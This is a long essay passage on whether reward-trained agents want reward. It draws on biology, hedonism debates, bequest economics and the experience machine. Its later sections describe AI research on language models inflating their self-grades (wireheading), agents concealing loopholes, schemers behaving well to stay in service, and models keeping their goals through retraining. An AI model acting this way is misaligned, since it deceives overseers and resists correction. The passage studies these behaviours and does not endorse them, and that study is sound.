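In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon argue that a single reward can't represent an organism's goal of replicating, which extends across generations. They argue, for a different reason, that it also can't represent the goals the organism pursues within its lifetime.

They say completeness fails at the level of generations, because evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers and there is no fact about which is better. This objection seems weak when applied to an agent's goals. The completeness axiom concerns one agent's preferences among its own prospects, and a grasshopper might have complete preferences even if nobody can rank it against grass.

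Their argument about goals within a lifetime is stronger. Many bodily needs require an organism to stay within limits rather than get as much of something as possible. An animal might gather food as long as its average risk of death stays below some level. Like the gardener's rule about not running down the well, such a goal can violate the independence axiom.

Hamidi and Deacon also point out that evolution has no aims, so it can't be the agent whose purpose the insect serves. The young that hatch in spring help explain why the insect has its reward, but that explanation doesn't require anyone to want them to hatch. A human designer, however, can have aims. Someone who builds a robot to plant trees may want the fruit, and can give the robot a reward for planting without making it want the fruit.

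Hamidi and Deacon discuss the hypothesis that selection can happen within a single life, not just over generations. Patterns of brain activity might copy themselves, vary and compete, and some of these patterns could be reward functions. Hamidi and Deacon don't claim to have shown that this happens. There is better evidence that people can acquire new rewards quickly.

### Rewards that people adopt in the laboratory

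Some experiments give people a goal with no value outside the task and check whether reaching it works as a reward. Samuel McDougle and colleagues used abstract images that participants had seen only once. Molinaro and Collins (2023) report in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* that these images acquired value and contributed to brain signals involved in learning.

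Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, studied how people do this and why it is hard. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks of trials, the right key earned a point. In others, participants first saw two abstract images, one labelled as the goal, and the right key made the goal image appear. Participants saw each picture 12 times per block.

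The 54 participants analysed in the first experiment learned from the goal images but did better with points. Even in blocks with only one goal image, accuracy was 3 to 10 percentage points lower than with points (95 per cent interval), a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Accuracy fell further as the number of goal images rose from one to four, although participants had to remember only one on each trial.

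The second experiment, with 51 people, kept the number of goal images the same and changed how easy they were to summarise. The images were figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In the easy blocks, a single feature identified the goals. For example, every filled figure was a goal. In the hard blocks, participants needed all three features to identify the goals. Accuracy was 3 to 13 percentage points higher in the easy blocks, or about half a standard deviation, even though nobody had told participants to look for a rule.

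Molinaro and Collins call such a rule a *compressed reward function*. They propose that people first hold a goal in working memory, which leaves less room for learning how to reach it. A simple rule that covers the goals can then move into long-term memory and free up that room. Participants pressed a key to collect each goal image, and their average time fell from 422 to 316 milliseconds between the earlier and later blocks. People whose collection times differed more between conditions also showed larger differences in learning. This is a correlation, and Molinaro and Collins note that better learning could have made people faster. Their participants were all students at one university.

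#### When a goal outweighs the prize

An adopted goal can even make people prefer a worse option. Molinaro and Collins reanalysed data from 800 people who had learned about pairs of symbols. In some pairs, one symbol gave 10 points three quarters of the time and the other gave 10 points a quarter of the time. Other pairs had the same odds but gave 1 point instead of 10. Participants later chose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They chose the symbol worth more only 42 per cent of the time.

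Molinaro and Collins explain this by adding a reward for having made the best available choice:

$$\text{inner reward}=\omega\times\text{goal reached}+(1-\omega)\times\text{prize}$$

The average weight on the goal, ω, was 0.56. As a rough illustration, assume that a 10-point prize counts as 1, a 1-point prize as 0.1 and reaching the goal as 1, and that winning any prize feels like reaching the goal. The symbol that gives 10 points a quarter of the time is then worth 0.25 × (0.56 + 0.44) = 0.25. The symbol that gives 1 point three quarters of the time looks better, at 0.75 × (0.56 + 0.044) = 0.45.

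This model fitted the data better than its rivals overall, but it was the best fit for only about 34 per cent of participants. A model in which people judge each prize against the range of prizes on offer was the best fit for 19 per cent. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) sometimes asked people to pick the best option and sometimes the worst. How well an option fitted the current goal mattered more than its reward value, both for people's choices and for their brain activity.

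A person who decides to grow a tree might therefore find planting a sapling rewarding, even if they have never associated saplings with food or money. But the goal images in the 2026 study appeared within seconds of the right key press, so the experiments don't test whether people can learn from a goal whose outcome they will never see.

Compression also carries a risk, which Molinaro and Collins compare to the philosophical idea of value capture. In value capture, people drift towards a simple measure of something they care about and neglect the rest. For example, a gardener who wants thriving orchards might come to care about the number of saplings planted instead.

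### When the two kinds of gardener act differently

We have already seen that a gardener rewarded for planting and one rewarded for fruit behave differently after a move to sandy soil. Other changes to the garden can also make their behaviour differ. The original gardener values fruit at 5, while the other gets a reward of 3 from the act of planting and doesn't care about fruit. Both value an afternoon's rest at 1. Each knows its situation, and a second fruiting tree would add no value beyond the first.

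| Situation | Gardener rewarded for planting | Gardener that wants fruit |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary garden | Plants, 3 against 1 | Plants, 4 against 1.5 |
| Builders will pave the garden next week | Plants, 3 against 1 | Rests, 1 against 0 |
| A tree that is certain to fruit already grows there | Plants, 3 against 1 | Rests, 6 against 5 |
| If the gardener rests, a neighbour will plant a sapling with a 0.9 chance of fruiting | Plants, 3 against 1 | Rests, 5.5 against 4 |

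Psychologists use the same idea when they move a rat's water to see whether the rat is pursuing a goal or following a habit. *Neural Correlates of Emotion Regulation in the Ventral Prefrontal Cortex* explains that goal-directed actions also change when the outcome loses its value. The agent in the boxes experiment would probably fail such a test, because its reward would have favoured opening the boxes even if they had stayed empty all its life.

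A gardener that wants fruit but hasn't heard about the builders will plant in the doomed garden. So will one that wants fruit and also enjoys planting, since 3 is still more than 1. If the gardener knows about the builders, planting there shows that fruit isn't its only motive, but it doesn't show that the gardener is indifferent to fruit.

A more complicated inner reward could pass more of these tests. The gardener might enjoy planting only in unpaved gardens, or only where no tree already grows. But a designer has to foresee each exception, or natural selection has to have acted on similar cases. The optimal reward is optimal for a particular range of environments and isn't guaranteed to work well outside it. A reward computed from the gardener's beliefs needs no list of exceptions, because it falls whenever the gardener learns something that makes fruit less likely. It is just as much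 an inner reward as the enjoyment of planting, but the gardener needs some representation of the fruit to calculate it.

Under Turner's test, the gardener that enjoys planting could be either a reward-seeker or outcome-directed. It is a reward-seeker if it would reliably take a drug that gave the same reward without planting. If it would rather plant unrewarded, it is outcome-directed, but the outcome it wants is a sapling in the ground, so it will keep planting even in gardens that are about to be paved.

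## Evidence from people who act for what happens after their death

People write wills, buy life insurance and plant trees that won't give shade until after they die. The simplest way to explain this by received reward is to say that the satisfaction comes before death. On this account, a mother leaves her savings to her children because expecting them to be comfortable feels good while she is alive.

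This explanation applies a much older theory, psychological hedonism, to wills. It holds that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, lists the usual reasons for believing it. People generally feel pleased when they get what they want, they often deceive themselves about their motives, and parents teach children to behave well by rewarding and punishing them. Some people also argue that everyone must be selfish because everyone acts on their own desires. Feinberg replies that this confuses whose desire it is with what the desire is for, since the mother's own desire is about her children.

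### Whether the desire comes before the pleasure

Joseph Butler gave the classic reply to hedonism in a sermon first published in 1726. He argued that nobody would enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone unless they already had an appetite for food. Likewise, signing a will would give the mother no more satisfaction than signing for a parcel if she didn't already care what happened to her children.

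Feinberg makes the same point with a story about Abraham Lincoln, which may not be true. Lincoln stopped a coach to lift some drowning piglets out of the mud, then told his companion that he had acted selfishly, because otherwise he would have had no peace of mind all day. Feinberg answers that the piglets could not have disturbed Lincoln's peace of mind unless he cared about them. He adds William James's comparison with an ocean liner, which burns coal on every crossing even though that isn't the purpose of the voyage.

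Feinberg also distinguishes fulfilling a desire, which means that the desired thing happens, from the feeling of satisfaction that often follows. The mother's wish comes true or fails after her death, so she can't feel satisfied by the result. All her satisfaction comes from expecting it, and she would have had just as much if the money had later gone astray.

Hedonists have a good answer to Butler, stated by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Butler shows at most that the pleasure comes after the desire, but a hedonist needs only the *expectation* of pleasure to come before the desire. Suppose the mother's friends tell her that providing for their children gave them great peace of mind. She expects the same, and this makes her want to provide for hers. Lord Kames, an eighteenth-century Scottish judge, argued that we can't expect gratification from a good deed until we already want to do it,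 which would block this answer. Tilley (2018) replies in *Butler's Stone* that we can, for instance because someone we trust tells us the deed will be gratifying.

A bolder hedonist might say that every desire is a desire for pleasure, so that "I want my children to be secure" is a loose way of saying "I want the pleasure I connect with their being secure". Tilley finds this view implausible but points out that Butler's argument begs the question against it by assuming from the start that we desire things other than pleasure. He thinks Butler's premise is still useful against a tempting inference to hedonism, since if getting things pleases us because we wanted them, the pleasure is poor evidence that we wanted the pleasure.

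According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an egoist who isn't a hedonist can grant that people want particular things, such as playing hockey, and count the satisfaction of those desires as part of their own welfare. This is harder to say about the wishes in a will, which are carried out after the person has died, unless the dead can have welfare.

The argument from self-deception is also still open. Feinberg concedes that it contains no logical mistake, since any apparently generous act might have a hidden selfish motive. But he objects that a claim about everybody's motives needs a lot of empirical evidence, which its defenders hadn't supplied.

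### How economists describe a bequest

Economists say that people who value leaving money to others have a *bequest motive*. They add a term for the estate to the utility of the person's own spending:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big[S_t\,u(c_t)+D_t\,v(b_t)\big]$$

Here *S*<sub>t</sub> is the chance of being alive in year *t*, *u*(*c*<sub>t</sub>) is the utility of spending *c*<sub>t</sub> that year, *D*<sub>t</sub> is the chance of dying that year, and *v*(*b*<sub>t</sub>) is the value of leaving an estate of *b*<sub>t</sub>. The discount factor γ gives later years less weight. The term *v*(*b*<sub>t</sub>) counts once, at death, and is zero for someone who doesn't care about leaving an estate.

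Someone who saves for a long retirement and dies early leaves an estate by accident, so economists can't count estates to find out how many people have a bequest motive. They need to know whether people would give something up to leave more.

Even when the motive is real, *v*(*b*) could stand for two different things. The mother might value the act of giving, in which case only the size of her gift matters. Economists call this "joy of giving" or "warm glow". Or she might be an altruist who values her children's welfare, in which case it matters how much they already have. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, use a utility function for charitable donors that includes both motives, and it works just as well for a will:

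$$U=(1-\alpha-\beta)\ln x+\alpha\ln(H+b)+\beta\ln b$$

The mother keeps *x* for herself and leaves *b* to her children, who already have *H*. The weight α measures how much she cares about what the children end up with, and β measures how much she cares about the size of her gift. The logarithms mean that each extra pound matters less than the one before.

Suppose a mother has £100,000 to divide and her children have £20,000. Three mothers with different weights would all leave £40,000. Now suppose the children receive £40,000 from elsewhere, so they have £60,000 before any bequest.

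| Mother's motive | Weights | Bequest when the children have 20 | Bequest when the children have 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism only | α = 0.5, β = 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Joy of giving only | α = 0, β = 0.4 | 40 | 40 |
| Both | α = 0.25, β = 0.2 | 40 | about 35 |

The altruistic mother wants her children to end up with half of the family's total. If the total is 120 and the children have 20, she leaves them 40 to bring them to 60. If the total is 160 and the children have 60, she leaves them 20 to bring them to 80. The mother who enjoys giving leaves 40 per cent of her own money in both cases.

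The two mothers also respond differently to a tax. If the government takes 10 from each mother and gives it to her children, the altruist cuts her bequest by the full 10, from 40 to 30, so her children still end up with 60. The mother who enjoys giving leaves 40 per cent of her remaining 90, which is 36, so she cuts her bequest by 4. Economists call this reduction *crowding out*. It is complete for the altruist and 40 per cent for the other mother.

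The distinction matters for received reward because the mother knows the size of her gift before she dies. The joy of giving could be an intrinsic reward that she receives when she signs the will, but she can't receive a reward from how her children fare after her death.

### Gifts that help and gifts that change nothing

Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, designed an experiment in which an altruist has no reason to give. Each student chose a charity, which was to receive $10 from the experimenter. The student also received $10 and could pass any of it to the charity, but the experimenter would then give that much less. Whatever the student did, the charity would get exactly $10. (In one session, both amounts were $15.)

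Of the 102 students who showed that they understood their gifts would not help the charity, 57 per cent still gave something, and the average gift was about 20 per cent of their money. In comparable experiments where gifts did help the charity, people gave between 30 and 50 per cent.

The result may overstate warm glow. A confused student could err only by giving, and fewer students gave in the sessions with a short quiz before the decision (51 per cent, against 77 per cent in the others). Crumpler and Grossman also acknowledge that some students may have given to save the experimenters money or to do what they thought the experimenters wanted.

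Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues ran an experiment in which gifts did make a difference. They paired each of 85 students with a different child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. The students could spend some of their money on books, which the American Red Cross would deliver to the child. The only other money for the books was a fixed amount from a foundation. Each student made six decisions with different amounts, and the researchers carried out one, chosen at random.

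Some of these decisions worked like the tax on the mother, moving $6 from the student's budget to the foundation's gift. When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10, students cut their own gifts by 94 cents for every dollar moved, close to what pure altruists would do. When it rose from $28 to $34, students cut theirs by only 77 cents per dollar. This fits a mixture of motives, because once a child has plenty of books, another book does less good but giving it feels just as nice. The evidence for this drop from 94 to 77 cents is fairly weak (p = 0.07 after adjusting for students who gave nothing or everything), though a related comparison that kept the students' own money fixed gave a clearer result (p = 0.013).

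The best-fitting weights for the group as a whole were 0.594 for altruism and 0.021 for warm glow. Looking at students individually, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues classed 37 as pure altruists, 33 as having both motives and 8 as giving only for the warm glow. They couldn't estimate weights for the other seven.

These weights don't fit the first experiment very well. When the charity's total is fixed, the utility function implies that a person will give β/(1 − α) of their money, which is 0.021/0.406, or about 5 per cent. Crumpler and Grossman's students gave about four times as much. A few people with a strong taste for giving, whom group averages conceal, could account for part of the gap, and so could a wish to help the experimenters. In any case, a person can care mostly about the recipient and still get something out of giving.

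The students who bought books never met the children, but most of them adjusted their gifts to what the child would receive, so their motive wasn't just the pleasure of handing over money. But a student who wanted the child to have books would make the same choices as one who wanted the pleasure of *believing* that the child had books. The second student's pleasure would be a belief-computed reward that rises and falls with the expected number of books. To tell these students apart, we need a case in which someone can believe that the child has books when the child doesn't.

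### The experience machine

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. While inside, they don't know they are in the tank. In the first version they come out every two years to choose more experiences, and in a 1989 version they can stay in for life. Someone who wants only pleasant experiences should plug in. Nozick expects most of us to refuse, because we want certain things to be true as well as to enjoy believing them.

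Nozick also imagines a "result machine", which produces in the world any result a person would have produced. A pure altruist should be happy to leave everything to it. Nozick finds such machines disturbing because they live our lives for us. The students who gave to a charity that would have got its $10 anyway might agree.

Researchers have since put versions of the choice to real people:

| Researcher | Choice | Share who chose the machine |
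|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine, or stay in reality | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | For a stranger who has spent half his life in each and was happier in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland | For a stranger who would be equally happy in either | 10% |

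Felipe De Brigard, who ran the second and third of these surveys, attributes the refusals to *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer things as they are. Many people would stay if they were already in the machine, though they should want to leave if they valued reality above all. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also suggests that people may refuse because they dislike risk. Dan Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger who was used to both lives, and a small majority then chose the machine.

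Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replies that status quo bias favours the machine in De Brigard's version, and that people can value reality while valuing pleasure more. This would explain why more people chose to leave the machine for a millionaire's life than for prison. To test this, Rowland made life in the machine and life in reality equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that the survey had no option for saying that the lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The result suggests that people value reality to some extent, but it doesn't show how much, since even a slight preference would be enough to decide between equally happy lives.

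The surveys were about what makes a life good for the person living it, which isn't quite the same as what moves people to act. Some participants refused the experience machine because they had responsibilities to others, and one philosopher wrote of being unable to ignore a husband and son. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such answers as failures to follow the instructions, because Nozick stipulates that nobody needs to stay behind to care for others. But these answers are among the most useful for understanding wills, because the people who gave them say they would give up pleasure for somebody else's sake.

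In a closer test for wills, a dying mother would choose between two documents. The first leaves her children everything, but once she signs it she will believe that they get nothing. The second leaves them nothing, but once she signs it she will believe that they get everything. She should sign the second if she wants the satisfaction of believing that they will get the money, and the first if she wants them to have it. Probably few parents would sign the second, but that is a guess, because none of these surveys included the question.

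A hedonist could still explain the first signature. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that most people prefer the less pleasant option in Nozick's original case, so hedonists have to appeal to unconscious desires that nobody has shown to exist. It does find it plausible that distress at the moment of choosing partly explains the refusals. The mother might likewise find it unbearable to sign the second document, even though the distress would last only a second and contentment would follow. But then her feelings would be guiding her choice without being what she is trying to obtain.

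### Pleasure as a signal for learning

Castelfranchi (2016), in *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge*, argues that pleasure is usually an internal reward that helps people learn what to pursue. When someone reaches a good outcome, perhaps by accident, pleasure marks that outcome as worth pursuing again. The goal is then normally the outcome rather than the pleasure. Castelfranchi allows for exceptions, such as the true hedonist who acts for pleasure itself. He also points out that achieving a goal often brings no particular pleasure, as when someone turns off a light.

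Desires can also bring pleasure in advance. According to Castelfranchi, a person who desires something imagines it vividly enough to feel some of the pleasure of having it. The mother may feel this when she pictures her children in a house with no mortgage. A hedonist would say she writes her will in order to get this pleasure. On Castelfranchi's account, the pleasure is part of her desire for their security and can strengthen that desire when it competes with others, such as her desire for a holiday.

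His account is a theory of how minds work, and the experiments described here don't test it directly. It would explain how the mother came to want something that will never please her. She could have learned to value her children's comfort from years of seeing them comfortable or in difficulty, just as the gardener learned to value fruit by eating plums in earlier summers.

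## Whether training by reward produces agents that want reward

If pleasure can teach people what to pursue without being the thing they pursue, reward might work the same way in machines. "Trained to maximise reward" describes the training program, which adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward, and leaves open what the agent itself aims at. A school that admits pupils by exam results selects for high marks, but some of the pupils care about marks and others care about chemistry. What a trained agent pursues depends partly on how reward changes it.

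### What one update does

Many artificial agents are neural networks, which use a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into a choice. *Policy gradient* methods let the network act, score the result and then change the weights:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(G-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the network takes action *a* after history *h*. The gradient, ∇, gives the change in the weights that would raise the logarithm of this probability fastest. *G* is the return that followed the action, *b* is a baseline such as the average return so far, and α sets the step size. The update makes an action more likely if its return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

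Suppose a trainer runs a simple robot gardener through many simulated afternoons. The robot has three internal signals, each on or off. It adds up the weights of the signals that are on and plants with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), where *s* is the sum. All the weights start at 0, so at first it plants half the time. One afternoon it plants and gets a reward of 1, against a baseline of 0.5. If the learning rate α is 1, the weight of each signal that was on rises by (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

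| Signal | State that afternoon | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare earth in view | On | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brick wall in view | On | 0 | 0.25 |
| Prediction that planting will earn reward | Off | 0 | 0 |

The next time the robot sees earth and a wall, the sum is 0.5 and it plants with a probability of 0.62. Reward entered the calculation only by setting the size and direction of the change. The robot didn't need to observe it, and the update gave the robot no interest in it. (The update did give the wall some influence, although the wall had nothing to do with the reward.)

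If the robot had been predicting reward when it planted, the third weight would also have risen to 0.25, and the robot would have begun to plant partly because it expected reward. So this kind of training can strengthen an interest in reward, but most easily in an agent that already thinks about reward when it does well.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* bases its argument on how reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In its example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever computations recognised the rubbish and picked it up. Later the robot learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press buttons, but the robot has no reason to want that. It even has a reason to avoid the button, because a robot that took to pressing it would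 let the rubbish pile up.

One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it must favour agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care above all about having as many descendants as possible. This reply shows that the selection argument doesn't prove that trained agents want reward, but it doesn't establish what they do want.

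Some theorems also guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the highest return. Turner answers that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world. An agent that tried every available action would soon destroy itself, and people can avoid a drug all their lives however rewarding it would be.

The essay covers only *model-free* policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world to plan. Critics, including the writer Gwern Branwen, object that many other algorithms do target reward. For example, a planner that predicts the reward from each possible plan and picks the highest is designed to aim at predicted reward. Turner accepts this about AIXI but doubts that real trained systems will come to resemble AIXI. Because people plan when a decision is important, the critics expect the most capable machines to do the same.

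Even a planner's aim depends on what it has learned about where reward comes from. If it has received reward only when fruit appeared, it may score plans by how much fruit they produce, and have no reason to use a delusion box until it learns that tampering also raises the reward signal.

Turner has since withdrawn one argument, which assumed that an agent learns about things like rubbish long before it learns about reward, so its first aims concern rubbish. But a language model has read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, including stories about intelligent machines that want it. This would be like the robot having the third signal on from the start. Turner still holds that reward is not by definition an agent's aim and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but he doesn't expect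 ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

### High reward and failed maximisers

Some experiments give agents control of their own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models on a task in three versions. In the first, the model graded its own work, and the grade was its reward. In the second, the model still graded its work, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In the third, the reward also came from outside, and the model did not grade its work.

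One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, summarised news articles. When its own grades were the reward, its average reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside rewards and no self-grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The model's grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined its reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence.

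Africa and Ting call this wireheading, and they prove that giving the top grade is the best policy for an agent that can set its own reward. But the model could have learned to give itself high grades out of habit, without wanting reward, because whenever it happened to give one, the update made high grades more likely. The experiment didn't test whether the model would look for reward elsewhere if high grades stopped earning it.

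Training by reward can also produce an agent that is bad at getting reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a grid where they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents got a reward for reaching the goal and intrinsic rewards for relieving three artificial needs: to see new things, pick things up and open doors. In some runs, they also had an action that reset all three needs at once.

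The intrinsic rewards could total at most 0.75 in an episode, however often the agent used the extra action. An agent that used it once or twice and also reached the goal could receive at least 1.46 on each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, so a reward maximiser would reach the goal. Yet agents with the extra action kept choosing almost at random and learned to reach the goal in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 runs for agents without it. When each use of the action reduced the reward by 0.1, agents learned to reach the goal in every run.

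These agents didn't maximise the reward they were trained on because an easy source of reward early in training had kept them from learning how to earn more. Their failure therefore gives little evidence of whether they wanted that reward.

### Reward today, reward for ever and later outcomes

An agent that wants reward may want it over a short period or a long one. The philosopher Carlsmith defines an *episode* as the stretch of time over which training directly adjusts an agent in response to the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, an episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because no update can respond to anything that happens after training ends.

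An agent's aims can still extend beyond the episode. Suppose a trainer rewards an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The agent might learn to want as many coins as possible within the ten minutes, or over all time. An agent with either aim can earn the same reward, and the training updates don't depend on what happens after the ten minutes end.

Now suppose that each day of the robot gardener's training is an episode, and that it normally earns 1 for planting. It can't use reward to get more trees. Three possible aims agree on an ordinary day but lead to different choices on other days:

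| Situation | Wants today's reward | Wants reward over all days | Wants trees to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting earns 1 today | Plants | Plants | Plants |
| Skipping today's planting earns 10 tomorrow | Plants | Skips | Plants |
| The owner will scrap the robot tonight and give no more reward | Has no reason to plant | Has no reason to plant | Plants |

If every training day is like the one in the first row, the robot earns the same reward whichever aim it has. Only the last column contains a goal about what happens after death.

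Even when designers define an episode as one day, training can favour behaviour that raises reward on later days. Carlsmith describes a test in which an agent can take 1 for itself each day or give 10 to the next day's agent. Giving every day would earn far more in the long run, but simple policy gradient methods learn to take the 1 because doing so earns more that day. Another method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each choice. An agent that has been giving tends to start the day with 10 from the day before, which raises its estimate for giving again. In experiments by David Krueger and colleagues, some Q-learning agents learned to give almost 90 per cent of the time, even though the designers had set the algorithm to ignore rewards on later days.

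A trainer can also encourage long-run aims through short episodes. In Carlsmith's example, people reward a model now for decisions that seem likely to raise a company's profits much later. Similarly, an owner who judges saplings well could reward the robot each evening for trees that will probably fruit after it is scrapped. If the owner is hard to fool, trying to grow trees that fruit may be the best way to earn the reward. The robot could then learn to care about what happens after it is scrapped, but it might instead learn to care about the owner's judgement.

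#### When episodes affect one another

If episodes never interact, training may do little to discourage an agent from wanting reward over all time. A language model might even start out counting reward from all its conversations, because people usually write about a model as one thing rather than as thousands of separate conversations.

The training pressure changes when one episode can affect another. Suppose the robot sometimes puts up a plastic sapling, and a separate episode rewards it for admitting this honestly. A robot that wants only the current episode's reward will confess, but one that wants reward across all episodes may keep quiet so that the owner doesn't close the loophole. It will then earn less in the honesty episode, so training pushes against the broader aim. A robot that understood this could confess for now to protect its aim. In some experiments, AI models have acted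 to keep their current goals through retraining.

### Several motives with the same behaviour

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extends the *behavioural selection model* that Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025. In this model, a motive is *fit* to the extent that it causes behaviour that helps the motive survive training and keep influencing the AI system once people use it. Very different motives can be about equally fit.

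Imagine that training rewards the robot gardener for mowing a lawn. It could mow for any of these reasons:

- It wants the reward, or wants its owner to keep using it. Redwood calls such an agent a *fitness-seeker*.
- It wants to plant trees years from now, and mows so that it will still be in service then. Redwood calls such an agent a *schemer*.
- It has a mixture of narrower motives, such as liking short grass and neat edges. Redwood calls this a *kludge*.

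If these motives produce identical lawns, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent ends up with. Redwood Research suggests that a single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a mixture. The schemer also has such a goal, but it needs an extra step of reasoning to connect mowing with trees. Training might remove this step, since the answer is always "mow". That would favour the fitness-seeker, but only if the extra reasoning is a disadvantage and training is thorough enough to remove it.

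Fitness-seekers also differ in what they want. One may want reward over the whole episode, another may want the return that follows a single action, and a third may want to be the system that people end up using. The first two behave alike if the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting.

An *honest test* could separate some of them. In this test, the developers truthfully offer an AI system control of its own reward inside an isolated computer. An agent that wants reward on the current episode should set the reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will replace it afterwards, while an agent that wants to stay in use should decline. Rejecting every system that takes the reward could therefore leave the developers with systems that hide what they want. Redwood presents these agents as idealised types and expects real motives to be mixed.

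It is unclear what a reward-seeker would do when no reward is on offer. It might act as though it were still in training. Redwood Research argues that such agents may respond to promises of distant reward, for example from a hostile country that promises to reward an AI system later for helping it now. Wanting reward can thus lead to very long-run plans, as long as the agent expects to receive the reward.

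#### How thoughts of reward could spread

A simple model shows why varied training might favour reward-seeking. Suppose that on a given task, a network reasons about reward with probability *p*. It earns *a* on average when it does and *b* when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its expected reward is

$$J=p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

Training changes *p* through its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is like the sum *s* in the robot example. The gradient raises the log-odds at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*), which is about 0.003 if *p* is 0.01, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5. The corresponding rate for the task skill is (1 − *p*)*b*(1 − *b*), or about 0.25. The skill therefore improves much faster and may catch up with reward reasoning before that reasoning becomes common.

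With 1,000 different tasks, reasoning about reward can instead get the stronger push, even though the network almost never used it at first. If this reasoning carries over perfectly from one task to another and task skills don't carry over at all, the pushes toward it add up to about 3, while each task skill still gets only 0.25.

This effect depends on three convenient assumptions: reasoning about reward helps on average, each attempt either clearly involves such reasoning or clearly doesn't, and better task skills don't also improve the attempts that involve it. In reality, ordinary skills such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks, which weakens the effect. Researchers can use the model to identify what they would need to measure, but not to predict whether a particular system will become a reward-seeker.

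### Inferring ends from behaviour

It is often unclear from someone's choice whether they want the thing for itself or as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may hate vegetables and want to be healthy. A helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

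A common way of teaching AI systems what people want can lead them to mistake means for ends. People choose between pairs of short sequences of behaviour, and the system looks for a reward function that explains their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens within each sequence. But someone who prefers to see a gardener dig may be thinking of the fruit that will follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps in this way, and the data are plentiful and varied enough, the learned reward for each state equals its value plus a constant. Value includes all the reward still to come, so the system treats useful steps as ends.

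A garden version of their main example shows how much damage this can do. Digging is worth −1 to the owner and leads the next day to a harvest worth 20, after which the gardener must wait 15 days before digging again. Each 17-day cycle is worth 19, or about 1.1 a day. Suppose a robot gardener learns the right value for fruit but mistakenly assigns digging a reward of 2. By its measure, a full cycle yields 22/17, or about 1.3 a day, while digging the same bed every day yields 2 a day. It therefore keeps digging and never harvests, and the owner loses 1 a day. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to the worst possible result, provided the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough.

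The same ambiguity arises when we try to infer a trained agent's aims from its behaviour. The agent might behave well in training to get reward, it might seek reward as a means to something later, or it might value the behaviour for its own sake. The way to tell these apart is to change what the agent believes about how its behaviour, the reward and the later outcome are connected.

### Changing what a model believes about reward

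In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether a language model's behaviour depends on what it believes its *grader* rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.

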